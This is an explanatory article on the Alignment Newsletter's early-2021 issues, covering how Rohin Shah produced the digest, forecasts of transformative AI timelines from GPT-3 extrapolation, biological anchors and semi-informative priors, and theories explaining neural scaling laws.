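# The Alignment Newsletter, January to March 2021

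## What the newsletter was and how an issue was made

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Rohin Shah founded it in April 2018 while a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote most of it until the last issue, #173, in July 2022. An ordinary issue contained summaries of several papers and blog posts. Many of the summaries were followed by an opinion, a signed paragraph in which the summariser judged the work. Shah also posted the issues on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research where many of the works he covered had first appeared.

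### From a reading list to a public digest

Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, and at the start of his fourth year he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). At a seminar there, somebody suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah recalled in *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (2019) that he already had a system for this and offered to do it for everyone. He wrote the digest only for CHAI for a little under two months before making it public. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. After an announcement, the list had 141 subscribers by the second issue and 889 a year later.

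The newsletter had far more subscribers than there were people in the field. Shah estimated that if most researchers in technical AI safety and in AI strategy and policy had subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five. He wrote for specialists and assumed readers knew their jargon, so he was surprised that other people found the newsletter useful.

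An issue took about 15 hours of Rohin Shah's time, plus two to five hours from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had begun contributing summaries in the autumn of 2018. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped to once a fortnight, and Shah called for more contributors. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that the newsletter then had eight active summarisers, the option of pay for everyone who helped, and a publisher, Georg Arndt, to take over production work from Shah. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule.

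By January 2021 Shah had finished his doctorate and joined DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as a research scientist on its technical AGI safety team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as versatile as a person.) The issue of 6 January, *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), opens with a notice that the newsletter "represents my personal views and not those of my employer", and later issues open with the same notice. In the comments on the 2019 retrospective, a reader had proposed a small independent publisher, partly so that nobody would need to worry about getting the "spin" of DeepMind or some other company. Shah replied that an organisation would be a high fixed cost for not much benefit. The worry was fair, since DeepMind's researchers wrote some of the work he covered, including both highlights of the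 last issue, which were papers on DeepMind's language models. The notice lets readers allow for any bias that comes from reviewing colleagues' work, though it can't remove that bias.

The newsletter stopped for more than five months after #171, in January 2022. When it returned in July, Shah explained in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* that he had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". One more full issue followed on 21 July. The mailing list was then near its largest recorded size, which was over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022 according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

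### The issues of early 2021 and the terms they assumed

Several issues of the quarter concern GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI presented in 2020. It was a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it was trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous quantity of text. It could then do a surprising amount without further training. If a user put a few examples of a task into the prompt, GPT-3 would often carry on with the task. Given a definition of the invented word "farduddle" (to jump up and down very fast), it wrote a plausible sentence about a little sister who got excited and started doing farduddles. "GPT-N" in the title of #136 stands for any larger models that might follow.

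Loss is a number measuring how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better. The usual measure for language models is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over a long text. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

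A scaling law is a power-law formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute (the total arithmetic done in training). The simplest form is *L* = (*c*/*x*)^*α*, where *x* is the quantity being increased and *c* and *α* are constants fitted to experiments. If *α* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in *x* multiplies the loss by about 0.79, whatever the starting value of *x*. Researchers can therefore use the results from small models to forecast the loss of a large one before training it. Scaling laws also help them divide a compute budget between model size and data. Shah later calculated that the scaling law that was standard in early 2021 implied using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as much data.

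None of this shows what a model with a given loss could do in the world, which is the hard part of forecasting. The forecasters covered in the newsletter wanted most to predict when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

Thirteen issues fell within the quarter. #132 appeared on 6 January and #133 a week later. Shah gave the count as #145 on 7 April, thirteen weeks and thirteen issues after #132, so the newsletter seems to have stayed weekly throughout. The dates marked "c." are estimated from that schedule and could be a day or two off. The titles follow Shah's index of the series, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018).

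| Issue | Date (2021) | Title |
|---|---|---|
| #132 | 6 January | Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate |
| #133 | 13 January | Building machines that can cooperate (with humans, institutions, or other machines) |
| #134 | c. 20 January | Underspecification as a cause of fragility to distribution shift |
| #135 | c. 27 January | Five properties of goal-directed systems |
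| #136 | c. 3 February | How well will GPT-N perform on downstream tasks? |
| #137 | c. 10 February | Quantifying the benefits of pretraining on downstream task performance |
| #138 | c. 17 February | Why AI governance should find problems rather than just solving them |
| #139 | c. 24 February | How the simplicity of reality explains the success of neural nets |
| #140 | c. 3 March | Theoretical models that predict scaling laws |
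| #141 | c. 10 March | The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3 and other large models |
| #142 | c. 17 March | The quest to understand a network well enough to reimplement it by hand |
| #143 | c. 24 March | How to make embedded agents that reason probabilistically about their environments |
| #144 | c. 31 March | How language models can also be finetuned for non-language tasks |

### Making an issue: the example of #136

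In 2019 Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that recommends new papers. He thought he could tell in about five minutes whether something belonged in the newsletter, but reading it properly and writing it up took much longer. Later in the spring of 2021 he told readers that, to be included, a work had to offer a new idea, with decent evidence that the idea was true or worth considering, and he had to see some way an alignment researcher might use it.

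Issue #136 included seven works and two notices, one for a careers survey and one for an online conference. The highlight, the item put first, was a post by Lukas Finnveden on what GPT-3's test results implied about larger models. In *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective*, Shah (2021) said he chose highlights by asking "does this seem good for researchers to know?" rather than whether something was the week's best work. He added that progress on a known problem could matter a great deal to the world and still not be worth every researcher's time.

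Asya Bergal wrote the summary of Finnveden's post, a contributor signing as Zach took one of the other papers, and Shah did the remaining five. Each entry separated the summary, which was meant to contain what the work's own authors would agree with, from the opinion, which gave the summariser's own beliefs. One of Shah's entries covered a paper by Nicholas Waytowich and colleagues, who had trained a program to play a small part of the video game StarCraft by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They rewarded it each time it completed a step described in English. In the summary, Shah explained the method and reported that it beat training on wins and losses alone. In the opinion, he pointed out that the language component handled only six instructions, which made it roughly equivalent to six hand-built detectors. He said the idea would be more valuable with a model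 that had already learned to connect language with images, such as OpenAI's CLIP, because this could spare people much of the work of specifying a task.

Zach's entry covered a method by Alex Turner and colleagues for keeping a program from causing side effects. The method penalises the program for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals. In a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, it caused fewer side effects than a standard algorithm but took longer to train. Zach called the results mixed because side effects increased when Turner and colleagues used more of these random goals, although one would expect them to decrease.

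Four of the seven works in #136 received an opinion. Occasionally a work received two. In #132, a contributor, Nicholas, summarised an essay urging people concerned about catastrophic risk to work on autonomous weapons. He doubted that every country could be brought into an agreement. Shah added a second opinion, in which he remained uncertain but thought the essay had moved the debate forward.

Shah considered the opinions probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that people write up ideas they believe in, so the literature leans positive, and that a researcher who did not do the work can help others judge its importance. But he had decided at the outset to avoid strong criticism of particular pieces of research, and he took his sharper disagreements to forum comments, emails and conversation. The summaries were also lenient, because Shah usually left out claims he thought wrong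 unless they were central to the work. A reader who knew a work only through the newsletter could therefore think better of it than Shah did, and a mild opinion is weak evidence that he had few objections.

Before or around publication, the draft often went to the people whose work it described. If the work had appeared on the Alignment Forum or its sister site LessWrong, a comment headed "Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter" would appear beneath it, frequently with a planned opinion, and anyone could reply. Finnveden's post has such a comment, and the published text is nearly identical, except that "short horizon length tasks" became "tasks with short horizon length". Other drafts changed more. The survey in #135 had its summary corrected at its authors' request, and a reader corrected #140. When Shah summarised a long written argument between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in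 November 2021, he emailed them the drafts to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. This was a good safeguard against misreading, and unusual for a digest, but it was less useful against summaries that were too kind, because authors have little reason to complain about those.

The finished summaries went into a spreadsheet, and a script Shah had written generated the email from it. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who also sent out a weekly list of changes to it. The email sorted its entries under standing headings. Issue #132 had highlights, technical AI alignment (with subheadings for research agendas, learning human intent, and forecasting), near-term concerns, and AI governance; other issues had sections for general AI progress and for news. Entries cited earlier issues by number in brackets, so a newcomer could trace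 a topic back. Bergal's entry on Finnveden cites four, including #102 on GPT-3 and #87 on scaling laws. Finally, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read the newsletter aloud and released the recording as a podcast.

### What had changed after three years

At the time of the retrospective on 7 April 2021, a week after the quarter ended, the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers. They opened about 39% of the emails and clicked a link in about 4%, down from just over 50% and 10 to 15% two years earlier. The number of opens per issue had still roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950. Shah wasn't much troubled by the falling rates, because he expected some people to lose interest over time and thought fuller summaries gave readers less need to click through to the original.

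Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" states the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An "explanation" also gives the insight behind the result, with jargon explained and examples added, so that readers don't need to read the paper. Shah had moved towards explanations, and a few of them filled a whole issue. In the survey that accompanied the retrospective, which received 66 responses, readers rated the newsletter 4.47 out of 5 overall and the ordinary summaries 4.27. They rated the full-issue summaries 3.88, the lowest of any component.

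Longer entries meant fewer of them, and Shah's selection had become more personal. By his own account, his views on alignment were changing every couple of months in 2018. By 2021 he had a fairly settled framework and chose articles partly by how well they agreed with it, and he expected that other researchers would have picked quite a different set. Nine other people could in theory contribute, but over half had stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah accepted this as a consequence of running a newsletter about his own views. He warned readers not to treat inclusion as an evaluation of anyone's work, because he was often wrong about a work's importance even by his own standards, and when he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it.

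These changes bear on a danger that Shah had raised in 2019. Because nearly everyone in the field read the same digest, researchers might all adopt a belief from the newsletter, then grow surer of it because their colleagues held it too. He wasn't too worried at the time. He argued that each issue contained so much that no single idea was likely to spread that way unless he repeated it often, and that his own frequently repeated opposition to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk had not dislodged it. The second argument may still have held in 2021, but the first had become weaker because each issue now covered fewer works, explained them at greater length, and came mostly from one person whose mind was largely made up.

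## Forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive

All three forecasts discussed here involve biological anchors, a forecasting method from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) summarizes the central version of the method. It estimates how many operations the human brain performs per second, multiplies this by ten in case neural networks are less efficient, and converts the result into a number of parameters. A scaling law then gives the number of training samples that a model of this size needs. The computation per sample depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting text, the horizon length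 is one token, or about a quarter of a second of human reading. For a task where it takes days to see whether a strategy works, it might be 100,000 times longer. Together these quantities give the training compute, which Cotra compared with projections of hardware prices and spending. With her settings, the median year for transformative AI was 2050.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

Biological anchors does not measure what existing models can do, and Finnveden's post, the highlight of #136, offered a way to add such a measurement. OpenAI had tested eight models, the largest of them GPT-3, on translation, general knowledge, reading comprehension, arithmetic and other tasks. Finnveden used the results from trials in which the prompt contained a few examples of each task. He sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that random guessing scored 0 and the best possible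 performance scored 1. He partly guessed the best possible performance, assuming it was about 5% above the human score where he had one.

Finnveden plotted the scores against the logarithm of the loss rather than against model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a graph based on size would have understated the benefit of scale. Using loss assumes that two models with equal loss will do about equally well on the tests, even if one is large and has seen little text while the other is small and has seen a lot.

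To estimate the computation needed to reach a given loss, he used OpenAI's scaling law, which gives the required model size *N* and number of training tokens *D*. Training on the data once takes about 6*ND* operations. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³.

Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 performed roughly as expected from the smaller models' results. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and s-curves, which flatten out as they near the maximum. He preferred the s-curves as a median guess, though he suspected they were a little pessimistic because the scores were still rising in a nearly straight line.

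Three categories didn't fit, because scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI barely moved until the largest models. (ANLI asks whether one statement is consistent with another, using questions people wrote to fool language models.) Finnveden thought that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow skills, easy once a model had found the trick. A commenter blamed the way GPT-3 receives text, in chunks of several characters, which forces it to learn what letters or digits each chunk contains before it can work with them. On either explanation, sudden jumps are a feature of particular tasks and needn't occur on all of them. Finnveden came to think that a great surprise from scaling alone was less likely.

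He estimated that near-optimal scores would require at least 1,000 times as much training compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach those scores with 100,000 to 1 million times as much, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and five to ten years of falling hardware prices might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

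Finnveden expected such a model to be more than sufficient for automating many tasks in customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. In the comments, a researcher in language processing doubted that it would be sufficient even for those tasks. The researcher argued that people who label test questions often disagree with one another, so a model that matches the human score may only have reached the point where the test is too noisy to show any remaining difference. The researcher added that much of the difficulty in customer service lies in connecting a model to a company's software and rules, which benchmarks of this kind don't measure. Finnveden agreed that high scores wouldn't be enough to automate journalism or management, but thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would often be good enough for routine tasks.

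Asya Bergal's summary in the Alignment Newsletter followed the post closely. She called the post excellent and asked for more work like it, especially attempts to break valuable jobs down into sets of benchmark scores that would suffice for automating them. She pointed readers to the argument in the comments and thought it plausible that much automation would arrive all at once, when a system became fairly general.

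Finnveden's curves, which were based on test scores, approached the maximum score at around 10¹⁵ parameters. This was close to Cotra's median estimate for the size of a transformative model, even though that estimate was based on the brain. Bergal was most struck by this agreement and took it as evidence that both estimates were in the right range.

The agreement between the two medians was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, about the size of GPT-3, to 10¹⁸. With a range that wide, they could agree without either being well founded. Finnveden called the agreement only "some evidence".

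Finnveden has since checked his curves twice. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) he added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and data. PaLM's average score fell on the trend. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language tests, and worse on factual questions and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden didn't consider the average very meaningful, since his weighting of the tests was arbitrary. He also noted that two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the trend.

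In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests he had been using. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell below it on pronouns and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. The average was again on the trend line. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, supports the general shape of the trend with broader evidence. It compared 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute on two newer collections of tests, and found a fairly smooth relationship between compute and performance, consistent with an s-curve.

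The link between scale and scores has therefore held up well, but estimates of the compute needed for a given score have not, because in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Data should grow in proportion to model size, not to roughly its 0.7th power. When Finnveden redrew his graph with the new scaling law, it implied faster progress. One estimate, from a discussion of the new graph, was that models would come 90% of the way to the maximum after about one more order of magnitude of compute, and 95% after about three. GPT-4 was already nearly two orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, so the total increase from GPT-3 is between three and five orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as near-optimal.

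Chinchilla moved Cotra's central estimate in the opposite direction, because her method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Finnveden reran his copy of her calculation and found that the median training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The agreement that had impressed Bergal depended partly on a scaling law that Chinchilla soon replaced.

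In 2022, Finnveden already described the old tests as almost solved, and in 2026 they barely distinguish leading models. They stopped being useful well before anyone could settle the harder question of how test scores translate into economic effects.

### Bees and the efficiency of neural networks

Cotra multiplied by ten to allow for neural networks being less efficient than brains, but that figure was little more than a judgment call. Guilhermo Costa tried to measure it in a post that Shah summarised in #141. Both bees and machine-learning models can learn to classify images from a few examples. Costa estimated how much computation each uses and, after a number of approximations, found that the models matched the bees with 1,000 times less computation.

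If the same ratio held for people and transformative models, and nothing else in Cotra's calculation changed, the median year would move from 2050 to 2035. Because the investigation was so uncertain, Costa suggested moving it only to about 2045.

Shah liked the post, particularly its easy-to-follow reasoning, but he didn't accept the figure of 1,000. He thought the comparison favoured the models. A bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find food, while an image classifier only classifies images. In what he more or less called a "wild" guess, he said a transformative model would use 20 times less computation than a human, which also gave him a date of about 2045. Costa had instead kept the ratio and discounted the conclusion.

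The date looks cautious even on Shah's own number. Going from ten times the brain's computation to a thousandth of it, a change of four orders of magnitude, moved the median by 15 years. Going to a twentieth is a change of about 2.3 orders of magnitude, so if the median moved in proportion, it would land near 2041. But Shah offered his figure as a rough guess and added that he hadn't yet allowed for doubts about Cotra's report as a whole. The entry's weakness is that it only links to his reasons for suspecting bias, so someone who read only the newsletter couldn't judge whether a factor of 20 was more reasonable than 5 or 200.

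### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Forecasts based on brains, bees or test scores all require some view of how AI works. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI without one. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), appeared on 25 March 2021, too late for nearly all of the quarter's issues. In it, he imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and who since then had heard only how much effort was going into the field and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. He considered what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

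He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*. He described the uncertainty about *p* with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). One can think of *a* and *b* as the numbers of imaginary successes and failures before the first real trial. The distribution's mean, *a*/(*a*+*b*), is the chance of success on that trial, or first-trial probability (ftp).

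Now suppose that *n* trials fail. For a given *p*, the chance of this is (1−*p*)^*n*. Bayes' rule multiplies the original density by that factor, and the result is another beta distribution with *b*+*n* in place of *b*. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore *a*/(*a*+*b*+*n*). Davidson usually set *a* to 1, which makes *a*+*b* equal to 1/ftp, and the formula becomes:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(*n* + 1/ftp)

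Laplace's rule of succession corresponds to an ftp of 1/2. After 64 years without AGI, to the end of 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without AGI is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson thought this far too high, since the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, and with one-month trials the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%. If the first-trial probability (ftp) is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the first year after 2020 is 1/364, and the chance of 16 more failures is 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4.2%.

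The answer now depends mostly on ftp. Davidson looked for guidance in four kinds of historical case:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He considered this the most informative comparison.
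- **Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** If there were ten of these and one expected fewer than half of one to succeed in a decade, ftp should be below 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming two in history, and adjusting for the pace of technological progress, he got an upper limit of 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** The chance of a solution in any given year was about 1/170. The data were the best of the four, but the resemblance to AGI was the weakest.

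He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all the arguments fairly weak. The range implies a probability of 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

Counting trials in calendar years doesn't account for the rapid growth of AI research, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research generally, so more trials would fit into the same period. In another version, he counted each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Here he used two of Cotra's biological comparisons, the computation in a human brain up to the age of 30 (about 10²⁴ operations) and in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution (about 10⁴¹).

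| What counts as a trial | Low ftp | Central ftp | High ftp | High ftp, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

*Probability of AGI by the end of 2036, from Davidson's report.*

The last column is for people who think the attempt to build AGI only became serious around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. On that view, the failures of earlier decades are no reason for pessimism. Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. The overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

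One objection is that research doesn't consist of independent trials with a constant chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 illustrated guide to the report, denied that a "first trial" was clear enough to have a probability and called the whole approach useless. Davidson granted that the assumption was unrealistic but thought it made little difference. He built alternative models in which AGI required several separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first century held fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred. This answers the objection about constant chances well, but it does less to answer the one about ftp, which is still estimated from loose historical comparisons.

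Others wanted to keep Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that this could have an odd consequence, in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and gives the rest to Laplace's rule, the rule makes early success so likely that after 64 years of failure the forecaster should be more than 90% sure AGI is impossible. That leaves less than 2% for AGI by 2036. Starting with a first-trial probability of 1/100 leaves 6.3%, so a forecaster who was less optimistic in 1956 should be more optimistic now. In the same discussion, Davidson conceded that knowing AGI hadn't arrived might have influenced his choice of first-trial probability, in which case his range was too low.

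The method's most serious weakness, which Davidson listed himself, is that it excludes all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. His overall estimate would fall from 8% to about 4% if 2028 ended without AGI, however capable AI had become by then. In the simple version with calendar years, counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the following ten years. That figure would be the same if AI research had produced nothing since GPT-3.

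The version based on compute at least takes account of the pace of investment, but the lower of Davidson's two scenarios for it soon looked too slow. In that scenario, he assumed that by 2036 the largest training run would cost $100 million and each dollar would buy 100 times as much computation as in 2020. Together these imply a run about 2,000 times the size of GPT-3's. GPT-4's training run, which Epoch AI estimated at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, was already nearly 70 times the size of GPT-3's in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than halfway to the 2036 figure with 13 years to go.

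## Research on why neural networks work and what is inside them

Cotra and Finnveden both relied on scaling laws that researchers had measured but couldn't explain. Without an explanation, it was hard to know whether a law would still hold for a model thousands of times larger than those used to measure it. Several issues in February and March 2021 covered attempts to explain these laws. Other entries covered research on whether two trained models with the same score work in the same way, and on what their neurons do.

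### Theories of scaling laws

In Alignment Newsletter #137, Asya Bergal summarised *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), in which Danny Hernandez and colleagues tested how far pretraining can substitute for data. They trained some models only on Python code, and others first on ordinary text, or on text and other programming languages, and then on Python. They measured the benefit of pretraining as the amount of extra Python that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, this benefit followed a power law in model size and in the amount of Python used for training. For models pretrained on text, making the model ten times larger multiplied the benefit by about 2.4, while using ten times more Python multiplied it by only 1.5.

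Shah thought that any theory of such regularities would have to assume something about the "simplicity of reality", the theme of #139. If the world had no patterns, the examples a network had seen would be no guide to the ones it hadn't. The highlight of Alignment Newsletter #140, a week later, was a pair of papers in which Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Jared Kaplan, Jaehoon Lee and Utkarsh Sharma made a specific assumption of this kind, that data have a low intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary. A photograph of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the angle changes, all the photographs lie along a one-dimensional curve in the space of possible images. If the brightness of the lamp varies too, they lie on a two-dimensional surface.

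Suppose a network is large enough to fit its *D* training points perfectly, and the points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension *d*. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat surface, and 2^*d* times as many in general. Dividing the distance by *s* takes *s*^*d* times as many, so the distance is proportional to *D*^(−1/*d*).

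The loss depends on how the network fills the gaps between training points. The crudest way is to give each new point the answer of the nearest training point, which makes the output piecewise constant. If the true function is smooth, the error grows in proportion to the distance to that training point, and the squared error falls as *D*^(−2/*d*). Networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, are piecewise linear and can join the training points with straight segments. These segments follow the slope of the true function and miss only its curvature, so the error grows with the square of the distance and the squared error falls as *D*^(−4/*d*). If *d* is 4, halving the loss takes four times as much data with the piecewise constant method and twice as much with the piecewise linear one. If *d* is 40, those factors rise to about a million and about a thousand.

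These exponents are lower limits, because a network may learn extra structure in the data and improve faster. Bahri and colleagues made a similar argument for model size, replacing *D* with the number of pieces a network can form. (Shah believed they measured this by the network's width.) They also described a second regime, in which the loss comes from the random choice of training examples. These errors cancel out on average but their squares don't, so the part of the loss that more data could remove falls as 1/*D*, whatever the dimension.

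To test the theory, Bahri and colleagues measured the exponent and the intrinsic dimension separately. In most cases the exponent was close to 4/*d*. Many of these experiments were artificial. The researchers trained one network to imitate another with random weights, which let them control *d*. Shah wasn't sure how well the results would carry over to real problems, though he thought the messier experiments on more realistic tasks supported the theory.

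For GPT, the exponent was well above 4/*d*. Shah counted this as consistent with the theory, which only rules out exponents below 4/*d*. But the intrinsic dimension *d* of language is high, so 4/*d* is small and the test was easy to pass. Forecasters needed the actual exponent for language models, and the theory gave them only a lower bound.

### The step that Shah withdrew

Shah's summary in #140 had justified the exponent 2/*d* with a Taylor series. Such a series approximates a function near a point by its value there, plus its slope times the distance, plus a term in the distance squared, and so on. Shah expanded the test loss around the nearest training point, where the loss is zero because the network fits that point perfectly. He wrote that the slope must also be zero there, because training had minimised the loss. This leaves the squared term, and since the distance scales as *D*^(−1/*d*),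 that term scales as *D*^(−2/*d*).

A reader objected in the comments that training fits a network to the values at the training points and not to the slopes around them, so it can't distinguish two functions that agree at every training point but have different slopes there. The reader then traced the confusion to the fact that training brings the slope of the loss to zero with respect to the network's parameters, whereas the Taylor series requires the slope with respect to the input. Shah agreed and added a note to the issue withdrawing the argument. He said he didn't have time to work out how the objection fit with the paper.

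The reader's example was a sine wave sampled at whole numbers. The formula in the comment, sin(*x*/π), isn't actually zero at whole numbers, but *f*(*x*) = sin(π*x*) is. Every training value is then 0, and a model that always outputs 0 fits them perfectly. The two common ways of measuring its error give different answers:

- **Squared error** is sin²(π*x*). Its slope is π sin(2π*x*), which is zero at every whole number.
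- **Absolute error** is |sin(π*x*)|. It has a sharp corner at every whole number, where the slope jumps from −π to π.

Doubling the distance from a training point, from 0.01 to 0.02, doubles the absolute error from about 0.031 to 0.063 and quadruples the squared error from about 0.0010 to 0.0039.

The reader was therefore right that Shah's reason was wrong, but Shah's result was correct for squared error. The slope of the loss vanishes at the training points because the error is squared, and this would happen even if the model's slope were wrong at every one of them. The same is true of any smooth loss that is lowest when the prediction is exactly right. Another commenter later reached much the same conclusion, and added that the exponent of the staircase is 1/*d* for absolute error. According to this commenter, the paper's graphs also include some models with an exponent of 2/*d*, so the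 limit of 4/*d* applies only where a network behaves like the straight segments.

### Memorisation and architecture as rival explanations

The following week, #141 included a theory that involves no generalisation. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Marcus Hutter imagined a learner that must sort items into two categories. It memorises the category of every item it has seen and answers "I don't know" to anything new. If the same item always comes up, the learner makes no errors after the first. If there are a huge number of equally likely items, it nearly always fails.

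Hutter got a power law from a case between these extremes, a Zipf distribution, in which a few items are very common and many others are rare. The *n*th most common item has a probability proportional to *n*^(−(*α*+1)), where *α* now describes the data rather than the loss. After *D* examples, the learner has probably met every item with a probability above about 1/*D*, or roughly the first *D*^(1/(*α*+1)) items. The combined probability of the remaining items is proportional to the number already met raised to the power −*α*, so the error falls as *D*^(−*α*/(*α*+1)). If *α* is 1, the exponent is 1/2. An exponent of 0.1 requires an *α* of 1/9, and so a much heavier tail.

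Shah found this less compelling than the theory in #140. He guessed that memorisation was too coarse a model and left out facts about neural networks that affect scaling. He also preferred to assume a low-dimensional surface rather than one specific distribution. The first reason is stronger, because neural networks often give correct answers about things they have never seen, which Hutter's learner can't do. The second is less persuasive for language, where word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. The two theories are also more similar than they seem. As noted in a discussion under #141, if the learner could also answer when a new item is close enough to an old one, it would become the nearest-neighbour method given enough data, and the argument about distances would apply again.

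Both theories derive the exponent from the structure of the data. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026) instead derives it mainly from the way language models are built. It divides the loss into three parts. The first comes from superposition, which means that a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the model's width. The second part is inversely proportional to the model's depth, because successive layers do similar work and mostly reduce error by averaging. The number of parameters *N* grows as the width squared times the depth, so if width and depth grow together, both parts fall as *N*^(−1/3). The third part comes from unfinished training. The functions that convert a model's output into probabilities and score them slow progress in a regular way, and this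 part falls as roughly *D*^(−1/3).

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had reported exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, both near Liu's one third. Liu also fitted the three-part formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla results, choosing those with the lowest loss:

| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Depth | 1 or 3 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
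| Data | 1/3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

This comes much closer to explaining real language models than the lower limit in #140 did. The match is a little less impressive than it looks in the table, because Liu used the data to choose between the two predictions for depth, and 0.30 is more than three standard errors below one third. Liu attributed that gap to measuring training time by the amount of data, which is inexact. For the Pythia family of models, whose training time could be calculated, the exponent was about one third.

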